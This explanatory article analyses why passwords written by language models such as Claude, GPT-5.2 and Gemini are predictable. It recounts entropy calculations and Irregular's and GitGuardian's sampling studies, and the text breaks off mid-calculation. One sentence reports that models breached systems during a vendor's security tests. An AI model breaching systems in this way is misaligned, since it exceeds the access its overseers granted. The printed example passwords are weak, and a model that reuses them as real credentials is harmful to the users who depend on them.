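# Why passwords written by language models are easy to guess

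## What makes a password hard to guess, and how a language model picks its characters

A password is a secret string of characters that a person or program uses to get into an account, database or device. It works only as long as nobody else can guess it, so security advice favours strings that a computer draws at random. Password managers generate such strings and store them. Some people now ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for a password instead. These models write text one small piece at a time, and they answer a request like "Please generate a password" with something like `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, also make up passwords this way when they set up a server or database, sometimes without the developer noticing.

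*Vibe Password Generation*, published by the security company Irregular in February 2026, showed that passwords written by language models repeat and follow patterns. One Claude model returned the string above 18 times in 50 requests, even though the string looks as random as any other 16 characters. This section explains how both can be true, starting with what "hard to guess" means and then how a model picks each character.

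### Strength belongs to the source

Nobody can tell whether that string is a strong password by looking at it, because its strength depends on how it was chosen. If a password manager picked each of the 16 characters at random from a set of 70, with every character equally likely, an attacker who knows this still faces about 3 × 10²⁹ possible strings, none likelier than the others. If the string came from a source that produces it a third of the time, an attacker who knows the source can try it first and will get in one time in three.

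For this reason security researchers measure the unpredictability of a password's source, usually as entropy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards for random generators, describes entropy in its *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025) as a property of a probability distribution, like a mean or a variance. Saying that a particular string "has 98 bits of entropy" is shorthand for saying that it came from a source with 98 bits of entropy.

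In *Naturally Rehearsing Passwords*, Blocki, Blum and Datta (2013) assume that the attacker knows the source of the password and also facts about the user. The only secret in their model is the string of random bits used to make the password. In one of their examples, a user picks a single word at random from a dictionary of 20,000. The attacker has the same dictionary and needs at most 20,000 guesses. With four random words, the maximum rises to 20,000⁴, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷. The extra safety comes entirely from the extra random choices. Assuming that the attacker knows the source is reasonable for language models, since anybody can ask the same model for a password a thousand times and count how often each one appears.

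### Two measures of entropy

Entropy comes in bits, and one bit is the unpredictability of a fair coin toss. If a source produces outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, its Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The term $-\log_2 p_i$ is the surprise of one outcome, which is 1 bit if its probability is 1/2 and 2 bits if it is 1/4. The formula averages that surprise over everything the source produces. If a source gives the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, its Shannon entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four letters were equally likely.

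Min-entropy ignores everything except the likeliest outcome:

$$H_{\min} = -\log_2 \left( \max_i p_i \right).$$

For the same four letters, A is the most likely outcome, with probability 1/2, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. NIST uses min-entropy in its standards for random generation because it is a worst-case measure. If a source has $m$ bits of min-entropy, an attacker's best single guess succeeds with probability at most $2^{-m}$.

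In the four-letter example, the Shannon entropy of 1.75 bits is close to the min-entropy of 1 bit, but for passwords the difference can be huge. Suppose a source returns one fixed password half the time, and otherwise picks 16 characters uniformly at random from a set of 70. Its min-entropy is 1 bit, because an attacker who tries the fixed password first succeeds half the time. Its Shannon entropy is about 50 bits, the same as for a uniform choice among 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, passwords. The very strong passwords in the other half raise this average, but they don't protect anyone who was given the fixed one.

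Which measure matters more depends on how many guesses the attacker gets. Blocki and colleagues distinguish an online attack, where the attacker enters guesses on a website until the site stops accepting them, from an offline attack, where the attacker has stolen the site's scrambled copies of the passwords and tests guesses privately. An online attacker may get only a few tries, in which case the probability of the few most likely passwords is nearly all that matters. An offline attacker is limited by computing power and can try passwords much further down the list of likely ones.

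The two measures agree when every outcome is equally likely, which is what a password generator aims for. Irregular's yardstick is an alphabet of 26 uppercase letters, 26 lowercase letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols, 70 characters altogether. One even draw from it carries

$$\log_2 70 \approx 6.13 \text{ bits}.$$

Each additional draw multiplies the number of possible strings by 70, which adds 6.13 bits. Sixteen draws give 70¹⁶ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁹ strings, or about 98 bits. A machine testing a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion years to try them all.

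The sum is valid only if the draws are independent as well as even. If the second character tends to follow from the first, an attacker who has the first character right can guess the second more easily, so adding up 16 separate figures overstates the total.

### One step of generation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. A common word is often a single token, but a random-looking password contains few familiar sequences of characters. When Irregular ran a GPT-5.2 password through the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the tokens were basically single characters. The model therefore writes a password roughly one character at a time.

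At each step the model takes in all the text so far, meaning the user's request plus any characters already written, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The technical name for these scores is logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, so they are not probabilities yet. A function called softmax converts them. In the notation of Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, simplified a little, a token $v$ with score $z_v$ gets the probability

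$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} .$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

Suppose the model is about to write the first character of a password and, to keep the arithmetic short, there are only three candidates: G with a score of 2, k with 1 and x with 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Softmax gives G a probability of 67%, k 24% and x 9%.

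A separate and far simpler program, the sampler, then uses these probabilities to choose a character. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one. The probabilities lie end to end along the line, so that G covers the stretch from 0 to 0.67, k the stretch from 0.67 to 0.91, and x the rest. The sampler takes a number between 0 and 1 from an ordinary pseudorandom number generator, a routine that expands a starting value (the seed) into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The sampler then adds the character that covers that point to the password, so 0.71 gives k. The model computes new scores for the second character, with k now part of the text it reads.

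Most serving software makes the draw another way, according to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying language model output. The software adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. This method is faster on graphics chips and doesn't change how easy a password is to guess.

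Samplers also have settings that change the probabilities before a token is drawn. Temperature makes them more or less even. Truncation removes the least likely tokens and scales up the rest, and Aboulalaâ describes a form of it as the norm in chat systems. Truncation is sensible for ordinary prose, where one absurd word can spoil a paragraph, but in a password it can remove characters that a uniform draw would pick as often as any other.

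The probability of a complete password $c_1 c_2 \dots c_{16}$ is the product of 16 such probabilities, each of which depends on the characters before it:

$$P(c_1 \dots c_{16}) = \prod_{t=1}^{16} P(c_t \mid \text{request}, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

An even generator picks each character with probability 1/70, so it produces any given 16-character string about once in 3.3 × 10²⁹ passwords. If the most likely character at every position instead had a probability of 0.9, the string made up of those characters would have probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19. An attacker who knew that string would guess nearly one password in five at the first attempt. Even if the probability were only 0.45 at each position, the string would turn up about once in 350,000 passwords.

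### Where the randomness comes from

All the randomness in the output comes from the sampler's random numbers, not from the model's own calculation. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, treats the sampler as a function with two inputs, the model's probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1. The same prompt and the same random numbers therefore produce the same output. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this separation to generate alternative versions of student writing by storing the random numbers, changing the model's input, and replaying those numbers against the new scores. If the sampler uses no random numbers and always takes the top token, the same request should produce the same password every time.

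(In practice it doesn't quite. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the leftover variation to rounding. The order in which the hardware adds up numbers depends on how many requests the server is handling at once, and a different order rounds differently, so the scores can shift with the load. That may be enough to tip a near-tie between two tokens. It does nothing to even out a lopsided set of probabilities.)

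The model determines how the sampler's randomness is spread over the possible outputs, and much of that randomness can be lost in this step. A single random number can carry dozens of unpredictable bits. But if the model gives one character a 90% probability and another 10%, nine in ten of those numbers lead to the same character. The choice then has only 0.47 bits of Shannon entropy, or 0.15 bits of min-entropy, and no later processing can restore the rest. McKay (2026), in *Getting Randomness Right*, a guide to NIST's standards, states that the deterministic functions used to clean up raw random bits can reduce bias or pack the entropy into a shorter string, but cannot increase the entropy.

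A better source of random numbers inside the sampler would not make these passwords hard to guess, because an attacker doesn't need to predict those numbers. The attacker only needs to know which characters the model is most likely to pick.

### What a cryptographic random generator does differently

Password managers rely on a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator (CSPRNG), which is usually part of the operating system. Its core is also a deterministic program, which expands a seed into a long stream of bits. The computer collects the seed from something hard to predict, such as thermal noise in a circuit or small variations in processor timing.

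An ordinary pseudorandom generator does something similar, but a cryptographic one must meet a much stricter requirement. McKay says an adversary who watches the output should have at most a negligible advantage in telling it apart from evenly random bits. For this to hold, the seed and the generator's internal state must stay secret. If the state leaks, earlier output should remain safe, and a fresh seed should protect later output. According to NIST, an attacker who could carry out 2⁹⁶ encryptions, far beyond any real computer, would have about one chance in four billion of breaking a generator built on the AES-128 cipher.

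Turning the bits into characters also needs care. Seven bits can take 128 values, and 128 is not a multiple of 70. If a program wrapped the surplus values round to the start of the alphabet, 58 of the characters would be twice as likely as the other 12. To avoid this, the program can discard any value beyond the seventieth and draw again. Every allowed character then has the same chance at every position, whatever came before it, which justifies the figure of 98 bits.

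Softmax allows a language model to pick password characters uniformly at random. If the 70 allowed characters had equal scores at every step and all other tokens had very low ones, the sampler would be equally likely to pick any of the 70, and the only weakness left would be its random number generator. Irregular writes that the random generation of tokens is "by definition, predictable", which claims more than the mechanism supports. Training determines the scores, and whether they are equal has to be measured.

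Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested a simpler request than a password. They asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and the models picked some digits, including 7, much more often than others. The sampler is separate from the model, so the choice is even only if the model gives each digit the same probability before the draw, which the tested models failed to do. For passwords, the remaining questions are how uneven the probabilities are, what made them uneven, and whether anyone can correct them.

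## Asking a model for a password fifty times: Irregular's test

Irregular, an Israeli AI security lab formerly called Pattern Labs, tested how uneven models' choices are in the simplest way, by asking each of three models for a password 50 times and recording the answers. Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* reports that the company works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has business ties to two of the three companies whose models it tested. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later in 2026 Irregular had to tell four AI labs that their models had breached systems during its security tests. The password study's results don't depend much on trust in the company, because it printed the passwords and anyone can recount them.

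### The design

Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the prompt "Please generate a password." The prompt didn't specify a length or set of characters. The Claude requests went through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that lets programs call a model directly, and the GPT requests through OpenAI's interface for developers. The temperature was 0.7, which makes likely characters somewhat more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities. Irregular calls this a common, recommended value, but admits that the coding agent that wrote the test scripts chose it and that the researchers only noticed afterwards.

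Irregular made each of the 50 requests in a new conversation. If a model writes 50 passwords in one chat, the earlier ones can influence the later ones. The model might repeat them, or it might avoid them, which would obscure its usual patterns. An attacker wants to know what password a stranger got by opening a new chat and asking once. Separate conversations make the 50 answers independent draws from the same distribution as the stranger's password, so the share of answers that are a given password estimates its probability.

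The prompt also had to stay the same, because a differently worded request leads to different probabilities. If the test had used ten wordings five times each, the fifty passwords could have looked varied even if the model strongly favoured a particular password for each wording.

GPT-5.2 usually offered three to five passwords in one response, 135 in total. Irregular lists only the first from each response. This keeps the samples independent, because the second password in a response can depend on the first.

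Some press reports describe a different prompt. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack* says Irregular asked for secure 16-character passwords with special characters, numbers and letters. TechSpot gives the same request with "6-character", presumably a dropped digit. The printed passwords fit the study's own account better. Claude's are 14 to 16 characters long and GPT-5.2's are 16 to 24, which would be odd if the prompt had specified a length.

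### What came back

The figures in this table come from a recount of the printed lists, and some differ from what Irregular wrote about those lists.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different passwords in 50 | 30 | 49 | 50 |
| Length in characters | 14–16 | 16–24 | 14–18 |
| First character | `G` in 26 | `v` in 44 | `K` or `k` in 41 |
| A frequent opening | `G7$kL9#m` in 26 | `vQ7!mZ` in 21 | `kP9` in 15 |
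| Passwords that use a character twice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Claude returned `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` 18 times in 50 attempts. Three other passwords came back twice each, and 26 appeared once. Many of the passwords that appeared once closely resemble the most common one. Across all 50 attempts, 26 passwords start with `G`, and they all share the same first eight characters, `G7$kL9#m`. Two more match the most common password except that they start with `j` instead of `G` and lack the final `w`.

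Irregular also points out how few characters Claude used. `L`, `9`, `m`, `2`, `$` and `#` are in all 50 passwords. Of the 52 uppercase and lowercase letters, 30 never appear, and neither do the digits 0, 1, 3 and 6. If all 70 characters were equally likely, each would appear about eleven times in 50 passwords of this length.

Claude never used the asterisk either. Irregular suggests this is because Claude formats its answers in Markdown, where asterisks mark bold and italic text. That may be right. GPT-5.2 also left the asterisk out, but Gemini 3 Flash used it in 43 of its 50 passwords.

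GPT-5.2's passwords are longer and look more varied, but they follow a template. A typical one, `vQ7!mZ2#tL9@pR6$wX1&`, repeats the sequence letter, letter, digit, symbol five times. It has five symbols, while a string of 20 characters drawn uniformly at random from Irregular's set of 70 would have about two. The first symbol is nearly always an exclamation mark, and the digit before it is nearly always a 7. The pair `7!` appears in 45 of the 50 passwords.

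GPT-5.2 also repeated a password, which Irregular's commentary doesn't mention. `vK7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$` is in the list twice, and a third password differs from it by one letter. That is far fewer repeats than Claude's 18, but even one is very unlikely to happen by chance. Fifty passwords make 1,225 pairs, and if each password were 16 characters drawn uniformly at random, the chance that any pair matched would be about 4 in 10²⁷.

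Irregular understates two other patterns in its commentary. It writes that almost half of GPT-5.2's passwords beginning with `v` continue with `Q`, but 25 of the 44 do. It also writes that almost half of Gemini's passwords begin with `K` or `k`, but 41 of the 50 listed do, and the other nine all contain a `K` or `k` later on. Irregular may have counted only the lowercase `k`, which begins 21 of the passwords.

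Gemini 3 Flash never returned the same password twice, but some of its passwords differed by only one character. It returned `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4` both with and without a dollar sign at the end, and it returned both `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR5$` and `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR4$`. An attacker who had seen one password from either pair would soon try the other.

Irregular also looked briefly at two other Google models. Gemini 3 Pro added a warning not to use its password because the password had been "processed through servers", which is a fair worry but is unrelated to how easy the password is to guess. When Irregular asked the image generator Nano Banana Pro to draw a sticky note with a secure password on a monitor, it mostly wrote the example passphrase from a well-known xkcd comic about password strength. When the prompt asked it to choose a random password for the note, the passwords had the usual Gemini patterns.

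### Why missing repeats give the game away

None of Claude's 50 passwords contains a repeated character. Random strings of this length usually contain repeats. A 16-character password has 120 pairs of positions, and each pair matches with probability 1/70, so there are 1.7 matches on average. People tend to think random strings have no repeats, and Irregular suggests that Claude leaves them out because a repeat "looks like it's less random".

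The exact chance of having none is easy to work out. The first character can be anything. The second has to avoid one character, the third has to avoid two, and so on up to the sixteenth, which has to avoid fifteen:

$$\frac{70}{70} \times \frac{69}{70} \times \frac{68}{70} \times \cdots \times \frac{55}{70} \approx 0.156$$

About 16% of truly random 16-character passwords have no repeated characters. You learn almost nothing from seeing one such password, because a good generator produces one every six or seven tries.

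None of Claude's 50 passwords repeats a character. If all of them had 16 characters, the probability of this happening by chance would be 0.156⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹. Some are shorter, which makes repeats less likely (about 25% of random 14-character passwords have none), and one password appears 18 times. But even if every password had 14 characters and only the 30 different ones counted, the probability would still be below one in a billion billion. Across all three models, only one password in 150 uses a character twice (Gemini's `k9#vL2!mP9R&zQ5*`, with two 9s). Random draws with every character equally likely would have produced well over a hundred passwords with repeats.

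The lack of repeated characters within a password is a sign of the weakness, but does little harm in itself. A generator that drew characters evenly but never used one twice could still produce 15.6% of all possible 16-character strings, each equally likely, so it would lose only 2.7 of its 98 bits. The models' passwords are weak because they return to the same few characters in the same order. Irregular estimates that this loses Claude's passwords roughly 70 of the 98 bits.

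### How much fifty runs can tell

Fifty answers are enough to show that the passwords aren't random, but they give only a rough estimate of how often each one appears. Claude's most common password made up 36% of the sample. The usual 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about 24% to 50%, and even at the low end the password would be far too easy to guess.

The absence of repeats is much weaker evidence than their presence. Gemini 3 Flash gave 50 different passwords, but a source that picked evenly from a pool of only 1,000 passwords would also give 50 different ones 29% of the time. The lack of repeats therefore doesn't show that Gemini's passwords are meaningfully safer. Learning more requires looking at the characters inside them or taking a larger sample.

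After reading Irregular's study, GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked passwords and keys, collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models from 11 providers, 8,000 in total. Claude Opus 4.6 again repeated itself the most, with only 35% of its passwords unique. The share was higher in Irregular's list, at 60%, because that sample was smaller, and a model that favours certain passwords repeats them more as the sample grows. For models from the open Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, between 50% and 60% of passwords were unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password.

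Passwords from models that Irregular didn't test also contained repeated patterns. Llama 3.3 70B put the string `Gx#8dL` in 96% of its passwords, and Mistral Medium 3.1 put `x7#pL9` in 65%. Models from different companies also shared some fragments. The sequence `#kL9` appeared in passwords from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models, and in one password in Irregular's Gemini list.

The details differ, though, where the two studies tested the same model. GitGuardian found that Claude Opus always began with a lowercase letter, while 30 of the 50 passwords in Irregular's Opus list begin with a capital. It found `vQ7!mZ` in 6% of GPT-5.2's passwords, compared with 42% of Irregular's. These differences are too large to be due to chance. GitGuardian doesn't give its prompt, and the most likely explanation is that its wording or settings differed from Irregular's and that these affect which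 patterns a model produces most often.

The most important limit on Irregular's result is that its figures describe one request, sent in one way. The Claude requests through Bedrock also lacked the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic's own apps place before each conversation, and Irregular notes that Claude may behave a little differently with it. Someone who uses the Claude app, or who asks for "a strong password for my router", may well get a string that isn't in the printed list. An attacker would have to collect lists for the likely wordings, which would take a few thousand requests, or learn the general style of the passwords.

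The general style does seem to carry over. GitGuardian built Markov chains, simple statistical models that record how often each character follows another, and tested them on a second set of AI-written passwords. The chains identified the right provider 65% of the time and the right model 55% of the time. GitGuardian then ran them on 34 million passwords that had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and flagged about 28,000 (less than 0.1%) as written by a language model.

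Another sample of 50 Claude passwords, also generated by Irregular, contained only 23 different ones. The most common, `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR`, appeared ten times. *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (Manthorpe, 2026), which broke the story for Sky News, describes this sample, and the radio station Gaydio also carried the full text. The sample is different from the printed Opus 4.6 list, and the story doesn't name the version of Claude.

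Sky News then tried it, and the first password Claude wrote was `K9#mPx@4vLp2Qn8R`. This single password is useful evidence because Irregular had already named the favourite; without that, it would be worth almost nothing. The two passwords share their first six characters, a match that a generator picking each character with equal probability would produce about once in 118 billion tries.

All of these tests used models from early 2026 or earlier. Newer models may produce different strings or repeat them at different rates.

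### Kaspersky's earlier test

The security company Kaspersky had published a similar finding in April 2025. Alexey Antonov, who leads one of its data science teams, generated 1,000 passwords with models including ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek, then ran them through an algorithm that estimates how well a password would resist cracking (Kaspersky, 2025). By its estimates, 33% of ChatGPT's passwords were too weak, as were 87% of Llama's and 88% of DeepSeek's.

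Those percentages measure something different from Irregular's repeats. Kaspersky's *You shall not pass*, a 2024 study of leaked passwords, describes a smart guessing algorithm that learns which character combinations are common in a collection of users' passwords and tries those first. If the 2025 test used the same method, a model scores badly when its passwords resemble those people write. Llama and DeepSeek both produced such passwords, including `P@ssw0rd1` from Llama and `B@n@n@7` from DeepSeek, according to Digital Terminal's *Kaspersky Sounds Alarm on AI Password Generators This World Password Day*, a longer version of the announcement.

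ChatGPT's passwords looked random, so the algorithm passed two thirds of them. The seven examples that Digital Terminal prints suggest that this result overstates their strength. Three of them, `qLUx@^9Wp#YZ`, `LU#@^9WpYqxZ` and `YLU@x#Wp9q^Z`, contain the same 12 characters in different orders. Another three are also anagrams of each other, and the last has the same characters as those three except for a capital `P` in place of a lowercase one. None of the seven uses a character twice. An attacker who knew which 12 characters to use would have 12!, or about 480 million, orders to try, compared with 10²² possibilities if each of the 12 characters were chosen uniformly at random. Kaspersky picked these seven as illustrations, so they can't show how common such anagrams were among all of ChatGPT's passwords.

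The three models' passwords lack a digit or a special character about as often as random passwords do, so Kaspersky's criticism of them on this point doesn't hold up. Kaspersky found that 26% of ChatGPT's passwords lacked one or the other, as did 32% of Llama's and 29% of DeepSeek's. A fair generator that draws 12 characters from Irregular's alphabet does the same 36% of the time, or 27% of the time if it draws from all 94 characters that a standard keyboard can type. A website that requires both a digit and a symbol would reject a similar share of good random passwords.

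## Calculating how guessable the passwords are

A 16-character password from a good generator has about 98 bits of entropy. Irregular estimates that Claude's passwords have about 27 bits, and that a 20-character GPT-5.2 password has about 20 bits instead of more than 120. Both figures are for Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of the source, but Irregular used a different method for each, and each method has its own errors. Neither figure measures the chance that an attacker's first guess succeeds. That chance is easy to calculate from the printed list, and for Claude it is far higher than 27 bits would suggest.

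### Counting characters: Claude's 27 bits

For Claude, Irregular counted characters in the 50 passwords, one position at a time. The first character was `G` 26 times, `k` 9 times, `g` 7 times, and `x`, `T`, `j` and `K` twice each. Dividing by 50 turns these counts into estimated probabilities, and the Shannon formula then gives

$$0.52\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.52} + 0.18\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.18} + 0.14\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.14} + 4 \times 0.04\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.04} \approx 2.08 \text{ bits}.$$

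An even choice among 70 characters would give 6.13 bits.

A recount of the printed list gives similar results at the other positions. The second and sixth characters carry only 0.48 bits each, because 46 of the 50 passwords have a 7 and a 9 there. The thirteenth is the least predictable, at 2.85 bits. All 16 positions add up to 27.4 bits, which matches Irregular's figure. (Seventeen of the passwords are shorter than 16 characters, and this total leaves them out at the positions they don't reach. Treating the end of a password as one more character gives 27.9 bits.)

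Adding up the entropy of each position overstates the total, because the characters in Claude's passwords depend on one another. The fourth character has 1.61 bits of entropy on its own, but only 0.30 bits once the first character is known. The fifth character adds 1.34 bits to the sum, even though the first and fourth together determine it in every password on the list.

The most common password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, shows how large this error is. It appeared 18 times in 50 passwords. If the positions were independent, its probability would be 0.52 × 0.92 × 0.66 and so on through all 16 positions, or about 1 in 1,900.

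Treating each whole password as one outcome accounts for the dependence between character positions. One password has an estimated probability of 18/50, three have 2/50 each and 26 have 1/50 each, which gives a joint entropy of 4.02 bits for the sample. The sum of the entropies at each position is never lower than the joint entropy, and here it is almost seven times as high.

But 4.02 bits is too low an estimate for Claude. An estimate from 50 passwords can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, however good their source is. A perfect generator would almost certainly return 50 different passwords and score 5.64 bits instead of its true 98.

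Small samples also lower the estimate based on character counts, though less severely. Fifty uniformly random draws from 70 characters miss some characters and repeat others, so Irregular's method would estimate about 5.0 bits per position for a perfect generator instead of 6.13, or about 80 bits for the whole password instead of 98. The bias is smaller for Claude because it uses few characters at each position. A standard adjustment, the Miller–Madow correction, adds $(k-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits to a position where $k$ different characters appear among $N$ passwords. Over all positions, it adds about 1.5 bits, raising Claude's estimate from 27.4 bits to about 29.

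Larger samples make this bias negligible. In *That Was Then, This Is Now*, Oesch and Ruoti (2019) generated 147 million passwords to test the generators in password managers, partly with the same Shannon formula. They found several uneven character distributions that they would probably have missed with only 50 passwords per generator.

Dependence makes Irregular's figure too high, and this error is much larger than the other one, which makes the figure too low. The figure is therefore best read as a rough upper limit. The true Shannon entropy of Claude's passwords for this prompt is unlikely to be above 29 bits and may be far below it.

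### Reading the probabilities directly: GPT-5.2's 20 bits

Counting answers is only necessary when the model's probabilities are hidden. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) explains that the more often someone repeats a request, the closer the frequencies of the answers come to those probabilities. Anthropic doesn't let users see Claude's probabilities, but OpenAI's developer interface can return the log-probability of each token that GPT-5.2 writes, along with up to five of the most likely candidates at that step.

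These values are natural logarithms. In an example on OpenAI's user forum, *Understanding of logprob and top_logprob*, the most likely token has a log-probability of −0.757, so its probability is $e^{-0.757}$, or 47%. The sampler picked the third most likely token instead, at 12%, which is normal for a random draw.

Irregular asked GPT-5.2 for a password and examined the first one in its response, `V7m#Qp4!zL9@tR2^xN6$`. For the first character, the model assigned lowercase `v` a probability of 46.3%. `V` and `m` were the next most likely, at roughly one in ten each. All options outside the top five had a combined probability of 18.7%. Irregular treated these as a single sixth option and calculated an entropy of 2.19 bits for the first character.

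The exact tie between `V` and `m` may come from rounding. Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred from reported log-probabilities that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 compute their scores in a 16-bit format called BF16 (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*). In that format, scores between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of one eighth, so ties are common. If GPT-5.2 works the same way, the rounding changes individual probabilities by a few percent, which hardly affects the entropy.

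The first character was the least predictable. Most of the others had less than 1 bit each, and all 20 together had about 20 bits.

Adding positions is legitimate this time because each probability already takes account of the characters before it. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same property to score whole words. To get the log-probability of "sophisticated", it adds up the values for "s", "oph", "istic" and "ated", each computed with the earlier pieces in place. The matching rule for entropy, the chain rule, is

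$$H(C_1, \dots, C_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} H(C_t \mid C_1, \dots, C_{t-1}).$$

Each term on the right is an average over every possible beginning, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. For each term, Irregular measured the entropy after only the beginning that appeared in the password it happened to get. If the sampler drew that password from the same probabilities, the sum is an unbiased estimate, so averaging it over many passwords would give the true Shannon entropy. But one password isn't enough to tell how much the sum varies between passwords.

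This password may also be unusual. It starts with `V`, but in the GPT-5.2 list only one of the 50 passwords does, while 44 start with `v`. The characters after `v` could be more or less predictable than those after `V`. Repeating the calculation for a few dozen responses and averaging the results would show whether this password's result is typical.

Seeing only five alternatives also makes the estimate less certain. Counting all the other characters as one option gives the lowest entropy they could have. If the remaining 18.7% were spread evenly over the other 65 characters in the 70-character alphabet, the first position would have 3.3 bits instead of 2.19. The gap should be smaller at later positions, where less probability is left over, but the errors all lower the estimate, so the total of 20 bits is somewhat low for this password.

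Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had a similar problem in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, where they measured how models rate moral questions from 0 to 5. OpenAI's interface gave them probabilities for 20 alternatives, which sometimes left out one of the six digits. They gave a missing digit the smallest probability on the list, which slightly overstates the uncertainty. Running the password calculation both ways would have given a range.

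Irregular also seems to have made a slip at the fifteenth character. It writes that the model gave the digit 2 a probability of 99.7% there, and that the position had 0.004 bits of entropy. With one option at 99.7% and another at 0.3%, the entropy is

$$0.997\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.997} + 0.003\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.003} \approx 0.0043 + 0.0251 \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}.$$

The printed figure equals the first term alone, so Irregular may have left out the second. The figure would also be correct if the probability were 99.97% and Irregular had accidentally left out a 9. Either way, the total changes by less than 0.03 bits.

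Repeating the test will probably give slightly different numbers. *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API*, a developer's walkthrough, reports that the returned probabilities can vary noticeably between identical requests, and recommends averaging them over several requests. A forum thread, *Logprobs inconsistent between runs for 4o*, describes the same problem.

The alternatives may not be available. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that log-probability requests to GPT-5.2 began to fail. According to a reply about the GPT-5.4 series, the interface returns the drawn token's log-probability but an empty list of alternatives. That would still be enough to estimate the entropy. The drawn tokens' log-probabilities add up to the log of the whole password's probability $P$, and the average of $-\log_2 P$ over many passwords estimates the Shannon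 entropy. This method needs more passwords to give a steady estimate, but the five-alternative limit doesn't affect it.

### Do the 20 bits reflect the temperature setting?

The temperature setting may not have affected the log-probabilities Irregular reported. Irregular generated its password lists at a temperature of 0.7, but it doesn't give a temperature for the log-probability test. *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API* says that OpenAI computes log-probabilities from the model's raw scores, before applying temperature. The open-source server vLLM does the same, according to *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, a question on its forum.

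An experiment by Costa and colleagues gives some support for this. They used log-probabilities from OpenAI models to calculate what the answers should look like at different temperatures, then compared this with 50 actual answers per question at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The two agreed well. If the interface had already applied a low or high temperature to the log-probabilities, the calculation would have applied it twice and would not have matched the actual answers. But they tested models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, and GPT-5.2 could differ.

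If GPT-5.2 does work the same way, the 20 bits describe the model at a temperature of 1, where the sampler uses its probabilities unchanged. Converting a probability to another temperature $T$ takes one formula, given in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) in a slightly different notation:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At 0.7, a choice between two characters with probabilities of 90% and 10% becomes 96% and 4%, and its entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.25 bits. So at the temperature used for the lists, the same GPT-5.2 password would come out well below 20 bits. The exact figure can't be recovered, because the sum in the formula runs over every token in the vocabulary and Irregular had only five at each step. (If the sampler also drew the password at 0.7, the 20 bits mix two settings, with characters picked at one temperature and entropies measured at another.)

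The first character allows a rough check. The 46.3% probability of `v` rises to between 61% and 73% at a temperature of 0.7, depending on how the leftover 18.7% is divided. In the printed list, 88% of the passwords start with `v`, slightly more than chance alone would explain. The difference probably comes from the preceding text. The log-probabilities are for a password that followed the words "Here are a few strong password options", but GPT-5.2 opens its responses in various ways.

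Both GPT-5.2 results apply only to the model with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that the model accepts a temperature setting or a request for log-probabilities only when its reasoning effort is "none", the default, so it wrote these passwords without reasoning first.

### The first guess: min-entropy

In 1993 NIST standardised a program that made pronounceable passwords, and a year later researchers found that it produced some passwords more often than others. *Generating 56-bit passwords using Markov Models (and Charles Dickens)* (Clements, 2015) cites the program as an example of a generator that helps attackers, because they can try the more likely passwords first.

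Security researchers describe this advantage in two ways, according to Blocki and colleagues: the number of guesses it takes to crack a given share of passwords, or the share an attacker cracks with a given number of guesses. For a single guess, the answer follows directly from the min-entropy. Claude's favourite made up 18 of the 50 passwords, so the min-entropy is

$$-\log_2 \tfrac{18}{50} \approx 1.47 \text{ bits}.$$

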